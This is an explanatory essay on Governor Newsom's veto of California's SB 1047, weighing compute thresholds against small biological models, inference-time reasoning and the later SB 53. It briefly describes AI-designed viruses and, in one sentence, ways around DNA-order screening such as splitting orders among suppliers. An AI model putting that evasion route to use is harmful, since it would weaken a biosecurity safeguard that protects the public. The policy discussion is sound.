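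A founder can leave California without moving the company, though, and SB 1047 would have regulated the company. Some wealthy residents, reportedly including Google's co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, drew attention by leaving around the end of 2025, while a labor union was campaigning for a one-time 5% tax on Californian billionaires. They could avoid that tax by moving, which on Wiener's reading would not have worked for companies covered by SB 1047.

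## Was Newsom right to fault the focus on the largest models?

Newsom was right that the computing used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. Some models that design biological molecules carry serious risks although they are tiny by SB 1047's standard, and since 2024 developers have found ways to make general-purpose models more capable without much bigger training runs. But these are better reasons to add rules for other models than to reject rules for the largest ones. The most worrying abilities of general-purpose models have so far tended to appear first in those from a few large companies, and cheaper models have caught up later.

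### What the veto message argues

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom made four criticisms of the bill:

- smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as the large models it covered, or more so;
- by leaving them out, it could give the public "a false sense of security";
- it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data;
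- it lacked a basis in evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

The false-security argument depends on the claim about small models, but it also requires showing that the bill would lead legislators or the public to neglect the remaining danger. Newsom offered no evidence of that. Most laws cover only part of a problem, and people don't usually conclude that no law would be better. Newsom could also have signed the bill and asked for another one on small models.

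Newsom's argument about deployment misdescribed the bill. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but SB 1047 had no rules about functions. Its safety duties fell on the developer, not on a shop or hospital that used the model. Mowshowitz points out that regulating particular functions is what would burden basic ones. Newsom had a point about developers, since a company that trained a covered model only to answer billing questions would still have needed a safety protocol and an auditor. But answering billing questions doesn't require a model that costs $100 million to train, and other people could use such a capable model for much more.

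Newsom's demand for evidence was more reasonable. He wanted rules that would keep pace with the technology, and the bill only partly provided them, since the state could have updated the compute thresholds but not the dollar floors. But some of the evidence he wanted would have come from the tests and incident reports that the bill required.

Newsom didn't mention startups, open-source software, prison or companies leaving California in his veto message. He came closest to the opponents' predictions when he wrote of possibly "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also rejected some opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve and that the state should leave the matter to Congress. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

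### Too many developers or too few models?

Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it reached too few models, after opponents had spent months saying it would reach too many small developers. This was confusing enough that JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) describes him as finding the bill both "insufficiently broad" and "overly sweeping". Mowshowitz notes that a few weeks before the veto, Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect".

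Changing the thresholds could not have satisfied both Newsom and the opponents who feared for small developers. Suppose the legislature had answered Newsom by extending the bill to biological models trained with 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for new models. By the method used earlier, such a training run costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The hypothetical lean compliance program described earlier would cost at least $3 million a year, about 20 times as much. A university laboratory or a new biotechnology company could not have paid that, so the bill would have harmed small developers, as opponents predicted.

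The two complaints make sense together if the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models. Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, reporters whom Mowshowitz quotes, explained that small models sometimes help run electrical grids or handle medical records, while large ones may do low-risk work such as customer service. A law about uses would set rules for AI in grids and hospitals, whatever the size of the model. A small company that only published a model would have no duties under such a law, which is close to what Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz wanted when he asked for "zero liability at the model layer".

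This approach works well for many ordinary harms. If a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applications, a regulator can easily find the bank and order it to stop. The harm also depends heavily on the setting, since the same model might do no damage sorting photographs.

Regulating uses of AI would not necessarily have been better for startups, though. Far more startups use AI in products than train large models, so rules about uses would reach many companies that SB 1047 left alone. A startup selling an AI scheduling tool to hospitals, for example, might have had many duties under a law on AI in healthcare. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, warned of this after the veto. California already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI, which Ball, as quoted by Mowshowitz, considered "no way to run a civilized economy".

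Catastrophic misuse is also much harder to stop when the model is being used. A person planning a biological attack is already willing to break laws against murder, and won't register as a user of high-risk AI. If the model is open-weight, the person can run it privately and nobody else will see the request. Mowshowitz argues that only the developer can take precautions in such a case, because it decides whether the dangerous model exists and who can get it.

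He overstates this for biology, where someone who has designed a virus still has to make it. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead recommends requiring DNA manufacturers to screen every order for dangerous sequences. Screening would help regardless of which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all, and it would cost model developers nothing. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had made a similar argument when they asked for controls on the physical tools for making weapons.

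But screening has gaps too. Halstead warns that future AI tools might design agents that don't resemble any known pathogen, so a screening program wouldn't recognize them. Harvard's Belfer Center lists other ways around the physical barriers, including splitting an order among several suppliers and buying from one that doesn't screen. And half of the bill's most concrete examples of critical harm are cyberattacks, which need no laboratory and so have no equivalent of a DNA supplier.

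### Small models that design viruses

Biology provides the best evidence for Newsom's claim about small, specialized models. In August 2026, *Science* published work by researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute who had used AI to design complete viruses. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) explains that their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, work on similar principles to a chatbot but predict genetic sequences instead of text.

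The researchers trained the models on the DNA of millions of organisms, then fine-tuned them on about 14,000 relatives of ΦX174, a virus that infects only bacteria. According to Infobae's *Una IA creó virus funcionales desde cero* (2026), the models produced about 700,000 candidate designs. The team chose 285, had their DNA made and put it into *E. coli*. Sixteen produced working viruses, and a mixture of these killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus.

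Evo 2 was far too small for SB 1047 to cover. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fiftieth of the threshold for new models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that the biological models with known training compute used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations. Epoch also thinks that the quality and supply of data limit these models more than computing power does. If so, no compute threshold would reliably identify the dangerous ones, however low the legislature set it.

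The virus experiment was a scientific first, but it doesn't show that Evo is as dangerous as the models SB 1047 targeted. The new viruses can't infect people. According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, the researchers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. That exclusion also made Evo 2 worse at working with such viruses. But Epoch cautions that when a developer publishes a model's weights, others can restore a missing ability by fine-tuning the model on the excluded data.

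Other biological tools may be riskier. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that an earlier assessment by RAND and a partner put 13 of 57 leading tools in its "Red" category of highest concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools in an assessment of 57 were fully open source. Because the figures are consistent, both papers are probably describing the same assessment, which would mean that eight of the 13 "Red" tools were fully open source.

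Few developers of these tools take precautions. Epoch counted 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, including the large general models that companies test for biological risks. It found documented safeguards for 95% of the leading general models but only 1.4% of the others. Many of the others are harmless, but these figures still support Newsom's warning that a law about the largest models would leave out a part of the field where precautions are rare.

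Steph Guerra, lead author on a RAND study, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). She was more concerned about open-source tools and data than about those that drug companies keep private.

Biological tools also take skill to use. Halstead writes that a lack of scientific knowledge and programming experience would hold a novice back, but that a general-purpose model could provide some of each by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results. By July 2026 this had begun to happen. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports that AI agents can already carry out the first steps of selecting and operating several tools. It also warns that agents might help people restore abilities a tool's developer had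 removed. So part of the danger from small models depends on large ones, which SB 1047 would have required developers to test.

Lowering the thresholds would have been a poor way to cover biological tools, even if the legislature had wanted to cover them. SB 1047 relied on developers testing their own models for dangerous abilities. Testers can check whether a chatbot gives a novice information that experts already have. Halstead points out that testing a biological tool, however, could mean asking it to design a new and deadlier virus, then making the virus to see if it works. He recommends that governments start by reviewing what scientists have published about each tool.

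California could have passed a separate rule for biology alongside SB 1047, and the federal government had already tried one. As Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes, President Biden's 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Halstead counted only three publicly known models that seemed to exceed that threshold.

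### Better models without bigger training runs

General-purpose models provide a different argument against compute thresholds. When Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI had just released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This takes more computing during inference, when a model produces answers, as opposed to training, but it can solve problems that a model of the same size would otherwise get wrong.

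*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, credits much of the progress in AI since September 2024 to models using more compute at inference. SB 1047 counted only training compute, which was not unusual. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules that use compute thresholds and finds none that imposes duties based on inference compute.

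DeepSeek showed that a developer could add reasoning to an existing model with little extra computing power. It made DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, by further training DeepSeek-V3, which had used about a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold. DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers software could check and rewarded correct answers. In an early version, this raised the score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek later reported that the further training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had needed.

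R1 wasn't small or specialized, so it doesn't fit Newsom's description exactly. But it was cheap, its weights were public, and DeepSeek reported that it did about as well as o1 at mathematics and programming. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in early 2025 that it had done worse than any other model in his company's test of whether models give out rare information about biological weapons, but that he didn't think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet. He runs a competitor, but if his description was accurate, R1 had few safeguards and wasn't yet capable enough for that to matter much.

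GPT-5 is a more awkward case for the bill because it came from one of the companies that supporters most wanted to regulate. Epoch judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. OpenAI had concentrated on further training for reasoning, where extra computing power improved models faster than it would have in a larger initial run. Epoch expected later models to use more computing power again.

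SB 1047, which was meant for the most dangerous models, might therefore not have covered GPT-5. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 was under the bill's compute threshold, though not by enough to be sure the model fell below it. If GPT-5 used less computing than that estimate, its final training might also have cost less than $100 million, in which case the state could not have brought it under the bill by lowering the compute threshold. Yet OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and added safeguards as a precaution.

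That outcome isn't certain, because the bill didn't make clear which computing counted toward a model's total. But Newsom's warning about false security looks stronger here than it did for small models. The threshold could miss even the leading companies' products just because the companies had found a cheaper way to improve them.

### Where dangers appear first, and where they spread

Compute can still be a useful measure if the first model to gain a dangerous ability is usually an expensive one. Evidence from 2025 suggests this is true of general-purpose AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI said in April that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.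 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks.

In 2026, too, the most serious new capabilities and incidents involving general-purpose AI appeared first in models from the largest developers.

This evidence is biased because large developers also do most of the testing. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch's biological database had a documented risk assessment, and the leading general models accounted for 60% of those. A dangerous ability in a university's model might go unnoticed. But for general skills such as programming and planning, outsiders run the same public tests on models of every size and would probably notice if a cheap model had moved far ahead.

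A dangerous ability spreads beyond the company that develops it first. R1, which anyone could download, came out about four months after the early version of o1. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that, by outside estimates, the best open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Those estimates covered abilities in general, so the delay for cyberattacks might be different.

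Falling costs would have made this a growing problem for SB 1047. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and better methods reduce the computing needed by two-thirds every year. The bill would have required the developer of that model to test it. A year later, another company could get the same ability with about 7 × 10^25 operations, and a year after that with about 2 × 10^25, for around $30 million. The bill would not have covered either of the later models, so their developers could have published the weights without testing them.

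The bill would have been most useful during the first of those years. Tests of the expensive model would have shown what cheaper ones would soon be able to do, and the state could have used the time to require DNA screening, warn hospitals and power companies, or pass a law about the next group of developers. Without such a response, SB 1047 would only have delayed the danger. Newsom was right to worry that the state would regulate only the first company and then relax, but by vetoing the bill he also gave up the early warning from those tests.

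Specialized biological models don't follow this pattern, because their abilities can appear first in a university laboratory. They may eventually grow large enough for a general threshold to cover them, but they might already be dangerous years before then. Epoch AI found that the computing used for leading protein models had recently been growing about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, going from 10^24 operations to 10^26 would take about three and a half years.

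### What Newsom's expert group concluded

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked experts to help design better rules. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any particular bill.

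Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold:

| What the law measures | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer** | Number of employees | Small companies can build influential and risky models |
| **The cost of the model** | Training compute | Weak guide to risk, and quickly out of date |
| **The model's abilities** | Results of tests for dangerous skills | Experts don't agree on which tests to trust |
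| **The model's impact** | Number of commercial users | Nobody knows until after release, and open models are hard to track |

The group concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone. If they used it, it might work best as a low-cost first filter to find models that deserve closer attention. The group saw more promise in thresholds based on risk tests and real-world impact, but said neither was ready. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

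This largely supports Newsom's criticism of the threshold, but it doesn't support leaving large models unregulated. SB 1047 already used compute partly as a filter, since a developer that crossed the thresholds had to assess its model but could still release it if the risk was reasonable. But the bill had no way to catch a dangerous model below those thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel can alert regulators to a risky model below the compute threshold, and officials can consider factors besides compute, such as whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

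The group also explained why legislators keep choosing compute as the measure. A developer can estimate compute before training but can test a model only once it exists. Some of SB 1047's duties began before training, and they would make little sense if a company learned only afterward that it was covered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests can't check for every danger, and defends compute as a practical, though indirect, measure.

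Researchers have not settled the question. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) identifies three camps: one supports well-designed compute thresholds, another thinks lawmakers should avoid them, and a third would combine them with measures closer to the actual risk. Comments on the group's draft were also divided, though everyone who discussed compute thresholds accepted that they had significant flaws. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) defended thresholds as a way to keep a law narrow and proportionate, but agreed that the cutoffs would need updating.

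The legislature followed the group's advice only in part. SB 53 kept the compute threshold. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test to spare smaller startups, which went against the group's advice on ordinary measures of company size. The July version addressed the concern about small models. If the attorney general found that developers with less money, or those well behind the leaders, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a plan for dealing with it, but he could not have regulated those developers himself without a new law.

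### Reports about Newsom's motives

Several commentators didn't believe the official explanation. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill, and suggested that lobbying, concern for the industry or presidential ambitions had influenced him. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accused the governor of giving in to lobbyists. Neither writer produced direct evidence of Newsom's motives. Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball thought at least some of Newsom's words were sincere.

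Both sides pressed Newsom intensely. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking him to approve the bill, while Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song asking him to veto it. Newsom told the paper earlier that month that with some bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

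KQED's *California Blinks* reported Wiener's complaint that the governor's office had not engaged with him while the bill was in the legislature. If that is true, Newsom passed up several months when he could have asked for the bill to cover more models. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a less cynical explanation, that officials who couldn't judge the technical arguments might have heard so many warnings from the industry that a veto seemed safer. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, said that few politicians were willing to confront the largest technology companies.

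Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 is better evidence than any of these guesses. That law also focused on the largest developers, did nothing about small biological models and had no rules for high-risk uses. If the focus on the largest models was enough to justify a veto in 2024, it should have been enough a year later. He may have changed his mind after reading the experts' report, or accepted a narrow scope because SB 53 didn't ban the release of dangerous models or create new liability for damages. The industry had fought those two parts of SB 1047 hardest, though the veto message mentions neither.
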